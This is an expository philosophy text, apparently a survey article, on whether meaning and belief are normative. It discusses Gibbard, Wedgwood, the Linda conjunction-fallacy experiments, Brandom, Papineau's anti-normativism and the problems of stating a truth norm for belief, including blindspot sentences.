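In *Meaning and Normativity* (2012), Gibbard offers an argument that doesn't depend on rules for particular words, which Baker sets out in *Intuitions about Disagreement Do Not Support the Normativity of Meaning*. Jerry thinks that what a person means depends on her own dispositions, and Tyler thinks it depends on those of her community. Jerry and Tyler could agree about everything she and her neighbours are disposed to say, and about the brains and history of everyone in the community, and still disagree about what she means. They would not just be using the word "means" differently. Gibbard compares this with two people who agree on all the facts of a case but disagree about whether somebody acted well. He concludes that disputes about meaning are also about an "ought", namely which sentences the speaker ought to accept.

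Baker replies that disagreements of this kind are common. Two people can know everything about the Pope and still argue over whether he is a bachelor, though "bachelor" is not a normative word. Biologists who agree about every stage of human development may disagree about when a person begins to exist. Baker prefers a test based on R. M. Hare's story of a missionary among cannibals. The cannibals use the word "good" to recommend things, as the missionary does, but they apply it to treachery and collecting skulls. We would naturally say that they mean the same by it as he does and have terrible values. If they called red things "green" and green things "red", we would say that their colour words had different meanings from his. Baker argues that "means", unlike "good", fails tests like this one.

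He also doubts that the rules for "not" and "something" support Gibbard. Nobody ought to believe both that snow is white and that nothing is white, but this may be because evidence for a claim is evidence against its negation, or because there is a general requirement to keep one's attitudes coherent. The "ought" would then come from outside the content. This objection is less decisive than it seems, since evidence for a claim counts against its negation only because of what "not" means, which is what Gibbard was trying to explain. Still, it shows that Gibbard's rules can be genuine norms without being the source of the content.

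### Wedgwood's rational dispositions

In *Normativism defended*, Wedgwood (2007) holds that the principles of correctness and rationality that apply to a concept define what it is. To possess the concept, a person must be disposed to conform to the basic rational requirements for it. For a logical concept, this might be a disposition to accept certain fundamental inferences. For a concept like red, it might be a disposition to make certain judgements based on certain perceptual experiences.

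The norm selects which dispositions determine content. Suppose Sam is disposed to infer "the streets are wet" from "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the streets are wet". When tired, he is also disposed to infer "it is raining" from "the streets are wet" and the same conditional, which is a fallacy, since someone may have washed the streets. If all his dispositions determined what he meant by "if", he would mean something odd, perhaps "if and only if". Wedgwood can say that only the rational disposition counts, so that Sam has the ordinary concept and sometimes misuses it, and Kripke's problem about mistakes does not arise.

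This works only if we can tell which dispositions are rational, and which ones are rational depends on the content. An inference can be valid with "if and only if" but a fallacy with "if". So Wedgwood has to find the concept and the rational dispositions together, by asking which concept would make Sam's most basic dispositions rational. Davidson's observer does something similar with Nora. Rival accounts could select dispositions by the biological function of the mechanisms behind them, for example, and some philosophers would say that a function involves no "ought".

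### Linda

People often reason badly, which seems to be a problem for anyone who defines thought in terms of rationality. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) reported the most famous example of bad reasoning in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described a fictional woman, Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, and as a student had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second.

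This can't be right. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the probability that Linda is both can't be higher than the probability that she is a bank teller. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(A) for any A and B.

A charitable interpreter would look for a reading on which the students made no mistake. Perhaps they took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was *not* a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tried to exclude this reading by changing the option to say that Linda was a bank teller whether or not she was active in the feminist movement. Of the 75 people who saw this version, 57% still ranked the feminist bank teller as more probable. So the charitable reading may explain some of the answers, but not most of them.

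The result doesn't refute Davidson, who required people to be rational only for the most part. The students presumably have many ordinary true beliefs, which make it possible to see their judgment about Linda as an error about probability. The result doesn't threaten their grasp of "and" either, since they would agree that Linda is a bank teller if told that she is a feminist bank teller. It does call into question their grasp of the concept of probability.

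Wedgwood replies to evidence of this kind that a disposition need not show itself every time. A wine glass is still fragile when foam keeps it from breaking. Similarly, he holds that irrational people have the dispositions that go with their concepts, but that something interferes with those dispositions. In Linda's case, the description fits a feminist so much better than a bank teller that people may judge how well she matches each option instead of judging how likely it is.

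The same experiments offer some support for this. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one, 65% of people gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% did. People seem to have had the ability to reason correctly, but the first wording interfered with it. Another of their results is harder for Wedgwood to explain. They showed 58 people two arguments about Linda, the correct one that all feminist bank tellers are bank tellers, and another that she resembles a feminist more than a bank teller. Of these people, 65% found the second more persuasive. If they had a disposition to reason correctly that was merely blocked, one would expect a plain statement of the correct argument to unblock it.

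The reply also needs an independent account of what counts as interference. We can say what stops a glass from breaking without mentioning that it didn't break. But if "interference" just means whatever leads somebody to an irrational conclusion, no experiment could count against the claim that people are disposed to be rational. Wedgwood could look to psychology for such an account, since he leaves it to psychologists to discover the mechanisms that realize people's rational dispositions. What those mechanisms are is contingent, though, and they might not divide neatly into a rational disposition and the things that interfere with it.

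### Psychology without "oughts"

In *Resisting normativism in psychology*, Georges Rey (2007) opposes normativism, which he defines as the claim that any adequate theory of states with content involves considerations of value that the natural sciences don't essentially involve. On that view, to decide whether someone thinks that fish sleep, you have to judge the person's goodness or rationality, though you needn't do that to decide whether fish sleep. Rey thinks a psychologist can approach both questions in the same way, by looking for the causes and regularities that explain what happens.

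One of his reasons comes from the idea that parts of the mind are modules, systems that do a particular job without access to most of what the person knows. In the illusion of two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in or out, one line still looks longer after you have measured both. Psychologists explain this by saying that the visual system represents one line as longer. The measurement doesn't correct this representation, which would be irrational in a thinker, but nobody concludes that the visual system doesn't represent length. In a thesis that Rey directed, *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, Joel Gibson (2010) developed this into an argument against charity. He describes modules so irrational that the principle of charity could not make sense of them, although they would have states with content.

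Wedgwood can reply that he was talking about persons, and that the dispositions which give a person her concepts are hers and not those of some part of her visual system. This protects his view from the illusion. But if the visual system has states with content and no norm of rationality applies to it, then content as such does not require norms of rationality, and at most the contents that persons think do. To avoid this, he would have to argue that the visual system represents things only in some lesser sense.

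Rey also separates having a concept from reasoning well with it, much as linguists separate knowing a grammar from speaking without slips. In his view, apparent norms on thinking are better understood as connections of meaning. Anyone who has the concept of a bachelor can see that bachelors are unmarried, and a theory of the concept will mention this. The theory describes how the concept works, which doesn't imply that people have a duty to use it well.

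### Keeping score

Brandom, another American philosopher, looks for the norms in the way people treat one another. Suppose Omar says that the mushrooms in a basket are death caps. Others will treat him as *committed* to further claims, such as that the mushrooms are poisonous. They may ask what *entitles* him to his claim, and he may point to the pale gills and the cup at the base of the stem. If he adds that the mushrooms are safe to eat, they will treat him as having lost his entitlement. Brandom thinks that the content of Omar's claim, and of his belief if he is sincere, consists in his having taken up this position among the others. If Omar accepted none of these consequences and thought it absurd to be asked for reasons, he would only be making a noise, as a parrot might.

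Since the inference from "death cap" to "poisonous" depends on facts about mushrooms and not on logic, Brandom's account extends beyond words like "not". This partly answers Boghossian's objection about "water". Brandom doesn't need a short list of truths about water that everyone must accept, because all the inferences that people hold one another to can contribute to the word's meaning. But this makes it harder to see how two people ever have the same thought. A mycologist and a child draw very different conclusions from "there is a death cap under the oak", yet it seems the child can believe exactly what the mycologist told her.

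Errors like the Linda answers are less troubling if norms are social. *Whither Normativity?* describes this view in Wilfrid Sellars, who influenced Brandom. Sellars held that people come to think by being trained into norms of reasoning and word use, which their trainers have to enforce. A person can therefore stray very far from the norms and still count as thinking. On this view, the students who got the Linda problem wrong needed no hidden disposition to get it right, because it is enough that the rule for probabilities applied to them and that a statistics teacher would have been entitled to correct them.

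The social account has its own difficulty with error, since it must explain how everyone can be wrong. Brandom says that norms are in some sense our own creations, and he explains what is correct in terms of what people take to be correct. Yet a whole village may wrongly treat death caps as edible. He answers that people's attitudes can be correct or incorrect, so there are norms "all the way down", a phrase that has led critics to suspect a regress. *From Practical Attitude to Normative Status* defends Brandom by comparing language with paper money. A banknote has value because people accept it, and each is right to accept it because the others do, so their attitudes validate one another.

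The comparison seems to suit banknotes better than mushrooms. A piece of paper is good money if everyone treats it as good money, but death caps are poisonous however people treat them. Brandom's defenders can say that the villagers' shared attitudes only settle what they are talking about, and that the mushrooms' properties settle whether what they say is true. This seems right for the word "death cap", which could have stood for any mushroom. The reply is harder to apply to a dog that is digging where it buried a bone, because nobody holds the dog to any commitments, though it apparently has some idea where the bone is.

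### Twenty dollars

Critics of normativism often point out that a statement such as "she believes that it is snowing" does not seem to imply any "ought". Ulf Hlobil, who defends a content-determining view, replied in *Anti-Normativism Evaluated* (2015) with another comparison to money. The fact that a woman has twenty dollars implies nothing about what she or anyone else ought to do. But nobody could explain what dollars are without mentioning norms, such as who may issue them and what debts a person may pay with them. Without such norms, she would have only green paper. A fact can therefore depend on norms even though stating it implies no "ought", and facts about content could be like this.

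This is a good answer to the critics' argument. It works if "constitutive" means that a state could not exist unless certain norms were in force, and it doesn't depend on Boghossian's reading, on which understanding the state requires understanding the norm. A child can understand that her grandmother gave her twenty dollars without knowing anything about legal tender. But the comparison only removes an objection. We know that money depends on norms because we know how people set it up, and could watch it lose its value if they stopped honouring the rules. The normativist still has to show that the belief that it is snowing depends on norms in a similar way.

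Money, unlike a belief, works only through people who recognize it. A twenty-dollar note buys lunch because the cashier knows what it is, but Nora's belief that Tahiti is to the east leads her to board the ship whether or not anyone on the quay holds her to it. *Thoughts and oughts*, which argues for the social version, treats this as one of the two serious challenges to it. If other people's normative judgements constitute the content of a thought, it is hard to see how that content can cause anything. A defender might say that events in Nora's brain move her legs and that the norms settle only what those events are about. But then the fact that the events are about Tahiti has no effect on what she does, and Boghossian points out that much of ordinary psychology explains what people do by what they think.

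## The case that beliefs and other attitudes are plain psychological facts

Anti-normativists, who think that any norms on belief come from outside it, have to explain why we call beliefs correct and incorrect, and why it so often seems that people ought to believe what is true.

### Accurate measurements and correct beliefs

A surveyor measures a church tower and gets 41 metres. The tower is 41 metres tall, so her measurement is accurate, though nobody was obliged to make it. If she had got 43, the measurement would have been inaccurate. Whether she would also have done something she ought not to do depends on her purpose, since she might have been showing students how easily errors occur.

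Glüer and Wikforss think "correct" works in the same way for beliefs. When we call Maria's belief that the shop is open correct, we classify it as true. In *Against Content Normativity*, they accept that contents essentially have correctness conditions, but call this fact "normatively innocent". The normativist needs a further premise to get from this fact to a claim about what Maria ought to believe.

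Normativists reply with Gideon Rosen's distinction between being correct and what makes something correct. A performance of the *Moonlight Sonata* is correct because the pianist plays certain notes in a certain order. But someone who had never heard of the piece could write down every note she played without knowing that she had played it correctly. Calling the performance correct adds that it has the feature that makes performances of that piece correct. Similarly, normativists say, truth makes a belief correct, and truth itself may not be normative. But calling the belief correct adds that it has what beliefs need to have, and this addition is normative.

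Glüer and Wikforss answer this in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject, pointing out that the general notion of correctness Rosen describes also has normative and non-normative uses. In Rosen's example, a pianist who puts in wrong notes to make some children laugh plays the sonata incorrectly, but she hasn't done anything she ought not to do. The two readings of "correct" also count exactly the same beliefs as correct. So normativists have to show that a theory of content needs the normative reading, not just that such a reading is possible.

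Anandi Hattiangadi, another critic of normativism, argues that the supposed obligation lapses when nobody cares about it. An ordinary obligation may give way to a more important one, but it doesn't lapse because someone doesn't feel like meeting it. If I have promised to feed your cat, I can't get out of it by preferring to stay at home. Suppose two friends on a long train journey are telling each other tall stories, neither cares whether any of them is true, and one calls something green that isn't. On Hattiangadi's view, she has no obligation to apply the word "green" only to green things. Daniel Whiting, who defends the normativity of meaning, thinks she does break an obligation, though not a serious one. Claudine Verheggen objects that there is nothing to criticise in her use of the word, because she chose it precisely for what she means by it.

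Boghossian could accept Hattiangadi's verdict on the two friends and still hold that the "ought" governing belief doesn't depend on what anybody wants. The dispute is therefore about whether people do anything wrong by believing something false when they don't care about the truth and nothing else is at stake.

### Blades of grass

*There Are No Norms of Belief* (Papineau 2013) argues that belief has no norms of its own. Papineau agrees that people often ought to seek the truth, but thinks the reasons are always moral, personal or perhaps aesthetic. Doctors have a moral duty to find out how to cure diseases, and a football supporter has a personal interest in knowing when his team is playing. For some historians and scientists, the truth about their subject is worth having for its own sake. People also have a moral duty to drive carefully, but nobody concludes that driving has its own special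 kind of normativity, and Papineau sees no more need for one for belief.

Papineau takes the main objection to be that it is always wrong to believe something false, even when nothing of moral, personal or aesthetic value depends on it. He denies this. Nobody will ever need to know how many blades of grass there are on his lawn, and he thinks that someone who has a false belief about the number and keeps it to himself does nothing wrong. One could argue that people have a general duty to avoid error because they constantly pass on their beliefs and can't tell which facts will matter, but that reason doesn't apply to someone marooned for life on a desert island.

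Sometimes a false belief is even an advantage. In another of Papineau's examples, John comes from a family in which an untreatable cancer is common. He feels well and is confident that he doesn't have it, so he doesn't take the simple test that would tell him. He does have it, but his mistake makes no practical difference to anyone and spares him a great deal of distress. Papineau says that John has done nothing wrong.

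Most people would still call John's belief unjustified. Papineau accepts the description but compares it to calling a chess move "best." Suppose you don't care whether you win, and losing would badly upset your opponent. Moving your queen may be your best move, but it doesn't follow that you ought to make it. Calling the move "best" assumes that winning is worth something. Papineau thinks that calling a belief "unjustified" similarly assumes that avoiding error is worthwhile, which is usually but not always true.

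Papineau also asks how a special norm of truth would combine with John's other reasons. If the norm gives John a reason to take the test, we should be able to compare the strength of that reason with his reason to avoid distress. To do so, we would need some idea of how bad a false belief is when nothing else depends on it, and Papineau doubts that we have one. If we can't compare the two reasons, it is unclear how the norm bears on what John ought to do.

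A weakness of this example is that taking a test is an action, whereas the truth norm is about belief. A normativist can agree that John may skip the test and still say that he ought not to be so confident. Papineau notes that in all his examples people control what evidence they get, and none of them ignores evidence they already have. He suspects that people can't help matching their beliefs to the evidence they have, but he doesn't think it follows that they ought to. If you bet that you could keep your eyes open while something flew towards them, you would blink anyway, and it would be odd to say that you ought to have blinked.

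An anti-normativist can disagree with Papineau about the lawn. According to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Aim of Belief*, the book containing Papineau's paper, Paul Horwich regards avoiding falsehood as merely something people ought to want. This "ought" might extend to beliefs about blades of grass, but it wouldn't be part of what belief is, just as the fact that people ought to want peace isn't part of what peace is. Papineau says his thesis would survive even if people always ought to avoid false beliefs, as long as the reason was moral or personal.

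It is harder to say how such an "ought" arises. In *Normativity and Judgement* (1999), his published debate with Tanney, Papineau allowed that it could come simply from somebody's wanting the truth, but added that a paper by John Broome had persuaded him of a complication. It is necessarily true that if Tom is married, he has a spouse, but it doesn't follow that Tom necessarily has a spouse, even if he is married. In the same way, "you ought, if you want your car to go fast, to tune it well" doesn't imply that you ought to tune it, even if you do want it to go fast. By 2013, Papineau was deriving the "ought" only from ends that are valuable, whether or not anyone has adopted them. He accepts that value is puzzling, but points out that it is puzzling throughout philosophy, not only in the theory of belief.

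### What beliefs are for

Papineau still needs to explain what makes a state a belief rather than a desire, and he appeals to biological function. Each desire has the function of producing a particular result. A desire for food, for example, leads people to get food. Beliefs have the function of helping to select actions that will satisfy whatever desires are active, rather than producing particular results of their own. They can do this only if they carry information about how things are. This explains, without using "ought", why beliefs are to fit the world and the world is to fit desires.

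The American philosopher Fred Dretske also explained representation by function. On his account, a state represents something if it has the function of indicating it, as a fuel gauge has the function of indicating how much petrol is in the tank. People give gauges their functions, while evolution and learning give brain states theirs. A gauge that reads "full" when the tank is empty is wrong, but it hasn't violated any obligation. If false beliefs are wrong in this way, there can be mistakes in a world without norms.

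But one might think functions are already norms, since we say a heart is supposed to pump blood. The encyclopedia entry attributes a view of this kind to Benjamin Jarvis. Something is a map only if its purpose is to represent the world, and in that sense it ought to represent the world correctly. Jarvis says the same about beliefs. This "ought" applies to the belief and not to the believer, so nobody has to be able to comply with it.

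Papineau replies that a claim about biological function is only a historical claim about which of a thing's effects led natural selection to favour it. Evolution arguably shaped our knuckles for hitting people, but it doesn't follow that we ought to hit people. Papineau thinks evolution also shaped our beliefs to track the truth, but this doesn't show that they ought to track it.

The knuckle example is a good reply to anyone who wants to derive an instruction from a function. It is a less direct reply to Jarvis, who can say that a false belief is defective in the way a weak knuckle is, and leave open whether anyone should do something about it. But then belief is normative only in the way that knuckles and hearts are, and Boghossian wanted to show that Ebenezer's belief is normative in a way that his heart is not.

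### Believers and schmelievers

Papineau thinks the claim that a norm of truth "governs" belief is ambiguous. It may mean only that the norm applies to everyone who has beliefs. Papineau could accept this, since perhaps everyone has a moral duty to seek the truth. If the normativist adds that the norm doesn't come from morality or anything else outside belief, she is just asserting what he denies. The claim may instead mean that nobody counts as a believer without being sensitive to the norm, just as someone who completely ignored the rules of chess wouldn't be playing chess.

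To test the second claim, Papineau imagines a community of "schmelievers". Their perceptions produce states that track the truth and guide their actions as our beliefs do. But they don't require one another to have true states in general, and they aren't sensitive to any such norm. They can still take care to avoid mistakes when something valuable depends on it. Papineau says they do nothing wrong if they are careless about the number of blades of grass on a lawn. Perhaps our word "belief" doesn't apply to them, but that would show only that we reserve the word for people who hold one another to the truth, not that this practice is always worth following.

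Papineau's point also affects Boghossian's argument about Marco. Suppose Marco can't understand that Ebenezer believes something without thinking that Ebenezer ought to believe it only if it is true. This would show that people who use the concept of belief accept a norm, but it wouldn't show that the norm is valid. Nobody can understand the word "heretic" without knowing that some church forbids its members to believe certain things, yet an atheist can pick out the heretics while thinking that nobody is obliged to obey the ban. Boghossian could reply that the atheist can stop using the word "heretic", whereas we can't stop thinking of one another as having beliefs. But if Papineau is right about blinking, being unable to avoid something doesn't show that we ought to do it.

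If believers must be sensitive to a norm, it is also hard to count animals and infants as believers. In *Norms of Belief and Non-propositional Primal Beliefs*, Angelova-Elchinova (2024) argues that the usual norms of truth, knowledge and rationality all presuppose that believers reflect on their beliefs and have some control over them. Her example is a herd of small plant-eating dinosaurs that hear a predator coming and hide. Drawing on work in neuroscience, she argues that perception and emotion produce the most basic beliefs automatically. She wants to replace the usual norms with one that animals' beliefs can meet or fail to meet, so she isn't an anti-normativist. Shah and Velleman avoid the problem differently, by allowing that toddlers have beliefs without the concept of belief. The problem therefore arises only if normativists require every believer to be sensitive to the norm. How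 such a norm could guide anyone is a separate difficulty.

### Reasons that have nothing to do with truth

Susanna Rinard argues that practical considerations can be reasons for belief. For example, an athlete may perform better if she believes she will win, even if the odds are against her. Rima Basu argues that moral considerations also bear on what we ought to believe. A shop assistant may know that many people of a certain age steal from the shop, and yet wrong a particular teenager by believing he is a thief. The encyclopedia entry describes these arguments as a key challenge to normativism. If moral and practical norms apply to belief, and sometimes count for more than truth or evidence, there seems to be no one norm that makes belief what it is. Barry Maguire and Jack Woods, and Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini, allow that belief may have its own standard of correctness, but they doubt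 that this standard settles what a person "just plain ought" to believe, as the entry puts it.

This argument is too quick, because a norm can be outweighed and still be in force. A father who lets his young daughter take back a bad move is being kind, but he still breaks a rule of chess, and that rule is still part of what makes the game chess. Similarly, the truth norm could be essential to belief even if kindness sometimes mattered more.

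However, this defence makes the truth norm look like a rule of a game. Rowland, in *The Authoritative Normativity of Fitting Attitudes*, notes that "any old standard or norm" can provide "oughts". By the standards of a criminal gang, for example, members ought not to talk to the police, but this does not give them a good reason to keep quiet. Anti-normativists can accept that belief has a standard in this thin sense, but they deny that the standard has any authority of its own over what people ought to believe.

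In a reply to Papineau and others, Engel denies that the reasons compete. He says people can't weigh the aim of belief against other things the way they weigh their goals when acting. He relies on a common distinction between the right and wrong kinds of reason. The threat from Wald's demon, for example, may be a reason to want to believe that the earth is flat, but it isn't the right kind of reason for believing it.

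This deals well with the athlete, whose better performance is a reason to want to be confident but has no bearing on whether she will win. The teenager is harder, because we seem to object to the belief itself. In the example as described, Engel's side could plausibly say that the assistant's evidence is too weak, since this teenager may not steal even if many people of that age do. The argument from competing standards needs a case in which the evidence is strong and the belief still wrongs someone, and philosophers dispute whether any exist.

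### Whether the norm explains anything

Shah and Velleman posited the truth norm to explain transparency, so their case for it does not depend on what "correct" means. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof reject this explanation, and Steglich-Petersen thinks the deliberator's aim explains transparency without a norm. Cowie and Greenberg (2018), in *Constitutivism about Epistemic Normativity*, argue that any explanation that appeals to a norm faces a dilemma.

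They start from a point like Wald's about the bad haircut, that people can break norms they accept. The truth norm would explain transparency only if people were always motivated to do what they think is correct, but most philosophers who connect moral judgement with motivation allow for exceptions, such as weakness of will or depression.

The normativist could say instead that *rational* people are motivated to do what they take to be correct. But then the norm explains only why rational people consider nothing except the truth, and Cowie and Greenberg think this can be explained more simply by a theory on which rational belief, by its nature, responds only to evidence. Shah objected that such theories would exclude the belief of a mother who is convinced against the evidence that her son is innocent, but a theory of rational belief ought to exclude it. Engel has suggested that people sometimes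 recognise the truth norm and fail to follow it. If so, there is only a general tendency to explain, and a disposition to respond mostly to evidence is enough to explain it.

Shah and Velleman anticipated some of this in a footnote, where they wrote that someone who applies the truth norm need not be disposed to obey it, as long as she isn't disposed to obey an unrelated norm instead. Cowie and Greenberg reply that she could then be moved partly by comfort if she also cared about the truth, but transparency is supposed to exclude comfort altogether.

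The normativist could also say that belief differs from action because nobody can believe against their own judgement of what is correct. Philip Pettit and Michael Smith defend something like this. Cowie and Greenberg object that it makes judging a belief correct the same thing as having the belief. Their counterexample is Hume, who thought he had no reason to believe in an external world but couldn't help believing in it. This isn't a very good counterexample to the truth norm, since Hume did not judge his belief to be false. It is much harder to imagine someone who thinks "there is no external world" and believes that there is one. But if judging it correct to believe something is the same as believing it, the normativist doesn't gain much, because there is no step from the judgement to the belief for a norm to explain.

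Cowie and Greenberg apply the same dilemma to a puzzle that G. E. Moore noticed about sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". The sentence may well be true, since it often rains without my knowing, but it would be absurd for me to think it. A normativist might explain this by saying that anyone who accepts that it is raining is committed to its being correct to believe so. Someone who thought Moore's sentence would then be committed to "it is correct to believe that it is raining, but I don't believe it". Cowie and Greenberg don't find this absurd in the way that Moore's sentence is. Similarly, plenty of people could truthfully say "I ought to give money to charity, but I don't".

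Even if it is irrational not to do what you think you ought to do, as the normativist might add, the irrationality lies in failing to give the money, and admitting that failure may show self-knowledge. To show that believing Moore's sentence is irrational, the normativist would need the principle that rational people never admit to falling short of a standard they accept. Cowie and Greenberg see no good reason to believe this principle.

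Moore's puzzle about the sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" also has a simple solution that doesn't mention norms. If I believed the whole sentence, I would believe that it was raining, which would make the second half false. So nobody can believe the sentence and be right, as a moment's thought shows. A normativist can also say that such a belief could never be correct, but adding that nobody ought to hold it doesn't seem to make it any more absurd.

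Cowie and Greenberg conclude that two of the main reasons for positing the truth norm fail, and they expect other arguments of the same kind to fail too. This doesn't refute the norm itself. A normativist may also suspect that their reliance on a theory of *rational* belief brings the norm back in, since "rational" looks like a normative word.

### Rational relations without prescriptions

Papineau, Dretske and Rey are naturalists who hope to explain thought by causes, information and biological history. Glüer and Wikforss deny that rational relations between attitudes have to be prescriptions, but they say that their arguments don't support naturalism and that naturalism and normativism aren't the only options. Like Davidson, they can hold that a state is a belief only if it fits into a largely rational pattern with the thinker's other attitudes. They can also agree with him that no natural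 science could replace descriptions of that pattern.

They deny that the pattern consists of instructions to the thinker, and the comparison with a flock of birds applies here too. If someone departs too far from the rational pattern, she hasn't disobeyed anything, and we should conclude that she doesn't have the attitudes we thought she had. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of a person who misunderstands the word "arcane" and uses it as if it meant "ancient". If her reasoning is just what we would expect from someone thinking about what is ancient, she is using the concept *ancient*, not misusing the concept *arcane*.

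An opponent may say that a "rational" pattern is one that a person's attitudes ought to have, so calling a pattern rational already invokes a norm. But whether people ought to be rational is controversial. Suppose a man is convinced that all doctors are poisoners and that his sister is a doctor. Given these beliefs, it is rational for him to conclude that she is a poisoner, and an interpreter who knew about them would expect him to think so, but it hardly follows that he ought to.

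The normativist's best answer is that the "ought" has wide scope, so the man can and should comply by giving up his belief about doctors. Glüer and Wikforss can agree that this is good advice. But they would have to say that it is good for the usual reasons, such as the harm he might do to his sister, and that his beliefs would be about her even if nobody had any reason to give that advice.

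## Whether the truth norm can be stated without impossible demands

Papineau and the other critics of the truth norm doubt that it is in force or that it explains anything. In *Does thought imply ought?*, Bykvist and Hattiangadi (2007) raise a more basic doubt about whether the norm can be stated properly. They argue that its plausible wordings demand either the impossible or too little to matter.

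### Every truth there is

The strongest wording is also the simplest. If p stands for any content, it reads:

You ought to believe p if and only if p is true.

On one formulation of the truth norm, you ought to believe every truth and have no duty to believe anything else. But there are infinitely many truths, including one about the exact number of blades of grass on Papineau's lawn. Some are too long for anyone to grasp, since joining truths with "and" produces another truth, however many are joined. If "ought" implies "can", it is false that we ought to believe them all.

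In *Ought to Believe* (2008), Chrisman points out that we don't have the sort of control over our beliefs that we have over many ordinary actions. If the principle's "can" meant "can at will", the principle would therefore count against almost any norm on belief, including a norm of following the evidence. But the objection to the strong wording needs only the weaker claim that nobody could, by any means, come to believe every truth.

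Wedgwood suggests a restriction:

If you consider whether p, you ought to believe p if and only if p is true.

Nobody can consider a truth too long to grasp, and nobody will consider most of the trivial ones, so a norm limited to the truths a person considers would not require anyone to believe them. Bykvist and Hattiangadi accept that this restriction solves the problem of long truths, but they raise another kind of example against the norm.

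### Rain that nobody has noticed

Suppose the sentence "It is raining and nobody believes that it is raining" is about a village at three in the morning, when a shower has begun there. Ida wakes up and, before looking out of the window, wonders whether the sentence is true.

1. It is raining, and nobody believes that it is, so the sentence is true.
2. Ida is considering whether it is true, so under Wedgwood's norm she ought to believe it.
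3. Suppose she does believe it. She then believes its first half, that it is raining.
4. Somebody now believes that it is raining, so the second half of the sentence is false, and therefore so is the whole.
5. Since the sentence is false, Ida no longer has a duty to believe it.

The philosopher Roy Sorensen called such sentences blindspots. They can be true, but nobody can believe them and be right. "There are no believers" is another. Moore's sentence, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", is a blindspot only for the speaker, since other people can correctly believe the same thing about the speaker.

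Ida *can* believe the sentence, so the example doesn't break the usual principle that "ought" implies "can". Bykvist and Hattiangadi rely on the stronger principle that if you ought to do something, it must be possible to do it while you still ought to. This may be too strong. Suppose a museum guard has orders to be in the gallery if and only if nobody is there. Once he goes in, somebody is there and his duty lapses, yet he has done what the museum wanted. Ida's case is worse because doing her duty leaves her with a false belief. She can escape the duty by looking out of the window and believing only that it is raining, which makes the longer sentence false. But then the duty lapses without her having done what it required.

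One might exempt blindspots, so that the norm covers only what a person can truly believe, and add that nobody ought to believe the rest. Bykvist and Hattiangadi reply that Ida could truly believe each half of the rain sentence, so she ought to believe each. If it follows that she ought to believe the two together, she both ought and ought not to believe the whole sentence. Podlaskowski (2010), in *Unbelievable Thoughts and Doxastic Oughts*, denies that this follows when nobody can truly believe the whole. He cites Henry Kyburg's view that it can be rational to believe of each lottery ticket that it will lose without believing that they all will.

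This removes the contradiction, but the comparison isn't very close. Believing that one ticket will lose doesn't make another ticket win, whereas Ida's belief that it is raining makes the other half of the sentence false. She can't be right about both halves, even if she believes them separately. Podlaskowski allows for this by suggesting that the duty to believe truths may give way to other duties, such as a duty of consistency. The truth norm alone would then no longer determine what Ida ought to believe.

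### No duty to believe, and a duty not to

Boghossian avoids these demands by keeping only one direction:

You ought to believe p only if p is true.

This sounds like a ban on false beliefs, but it isn't one. Suppose the sky is clear and the farmer believes that it is raining. The formula makes truth a condition of having a duty to believe, and the condition isn't met. What follows is:

It is not the case that the farmer ought to believe that it is raining.

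What the normativist needs is:

The farmer ought not to believe that it is raining.

Having no duty to believe something differs from having a duty not to believe it, just as "visitors don't have to wear hats" differs from "visitors must not wear hats". If it isn't raining, the absence of a duty to believe that it is leaves the farmer free to believe what he likes about the rain. If it is raining, the formula still requires nothing of him, since it doesn't make truth enough to create a duty. A man whose beliefs were all false would therefore comply with it perfectly.

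The difference between having no obligation to do something and having an obligation not to do it is easy to miss in everyday English. "You should eat only ripe berries" forbids eating unripe ones, and Boghossian presumably wants the truth norm to forbid false beliefs in the same way. For that, the "not" must come after the "ought" in the formula.

### You may believe what is true

Whiting, in *Should I believe the truth*, argues that Bykvist and Hattiangadi's case depends on expressing correctness as a matter of what one ought to do. He expresses it as a permission:

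You may believe p if and only if p is true.

This formula doesn't require anyone to believe anything, so truths that are endless in number or impossible to grasp are no problem for it. It still forbids false beliefs, because "you may not" means "you ought not". Raleigh, in *Belief Norms and Blindspots*, independently arrived at an equivalent wording, "you ought not to believe p if and only if p is false".

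Blindspots remain slightly awkward. While the rain goes unnoticed, Ida is permitted to believe the rain sentence, but as soon as she does, she ought not to. Raleigh thinks this is harmless. Someone could begin to believe that it is raining just as the rain stops, and nobody would count it against the norm that it forbids the belief from then on. With a blindspot, the belief itself, rather than a change in the weather, makes the sentence false, which is a peculiarity of the sentence. Besides, Ida can work out in advance that she would be wrong to believe it, whether or not it is true now.

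He also considers a forward-looking norm, on which you ought not to believe p if and only if p would be false if you believed it. From the start, this norm forbids Ida to believe the rain sentence. Raleigh's reservation concerns the opposite kind of sentence, one that is false until somebody believes it, such as "there is no greatest prime number and somebody believes that there is no greatest prime number". The norm would let people grow increasingly confident of this sentence while it was still false. That seems a minor problem, since anyone who came to believe it would be right.

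Wei (2019), in *The Permissible Norm of Truth and "Ought Implies Can"*, argues that the permission runs into the same kind of problem as the obligation it replaced. If p is false, you ought not to believe it, and if "ought" implies "can", you must be able not to. But people seem unable to help believing some falsehoods. Patients with Capgras delusion are convinced that an impostor has replaced a close relative. The ancient Greeks had every reason to think that the morning star and the evening star were two bodies. And if I were a brain in a vat, I could perhaps briefly stop believing that I wasn't one, but I couldn't live my life that way.

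Whiting anticipated something like this with the example of a person who can't stop believing in aliens. He replied that "can" means "humanly possible", and that an attitude nobody could help having might not be a belief. Wei answers that the second reply assumes the disputed claim that belief is by nature subject to the truth norm.

Her answer seems right, but her examples vary in strength. The evidence made it reasonable for a Greek astronomer to believe in two stars, but a cautious one could still have suspended judgement. The delusion is a better case. Whiting could meet it by adopting a weaker "can", since it is logically possible for the patient not to believe in the impostor, but not for Ida to be right in believing the rain sentence. Blindspots would then be his only reason for preferring a permission, and he would have to drop his objection that human minds are too small for all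 the truths.

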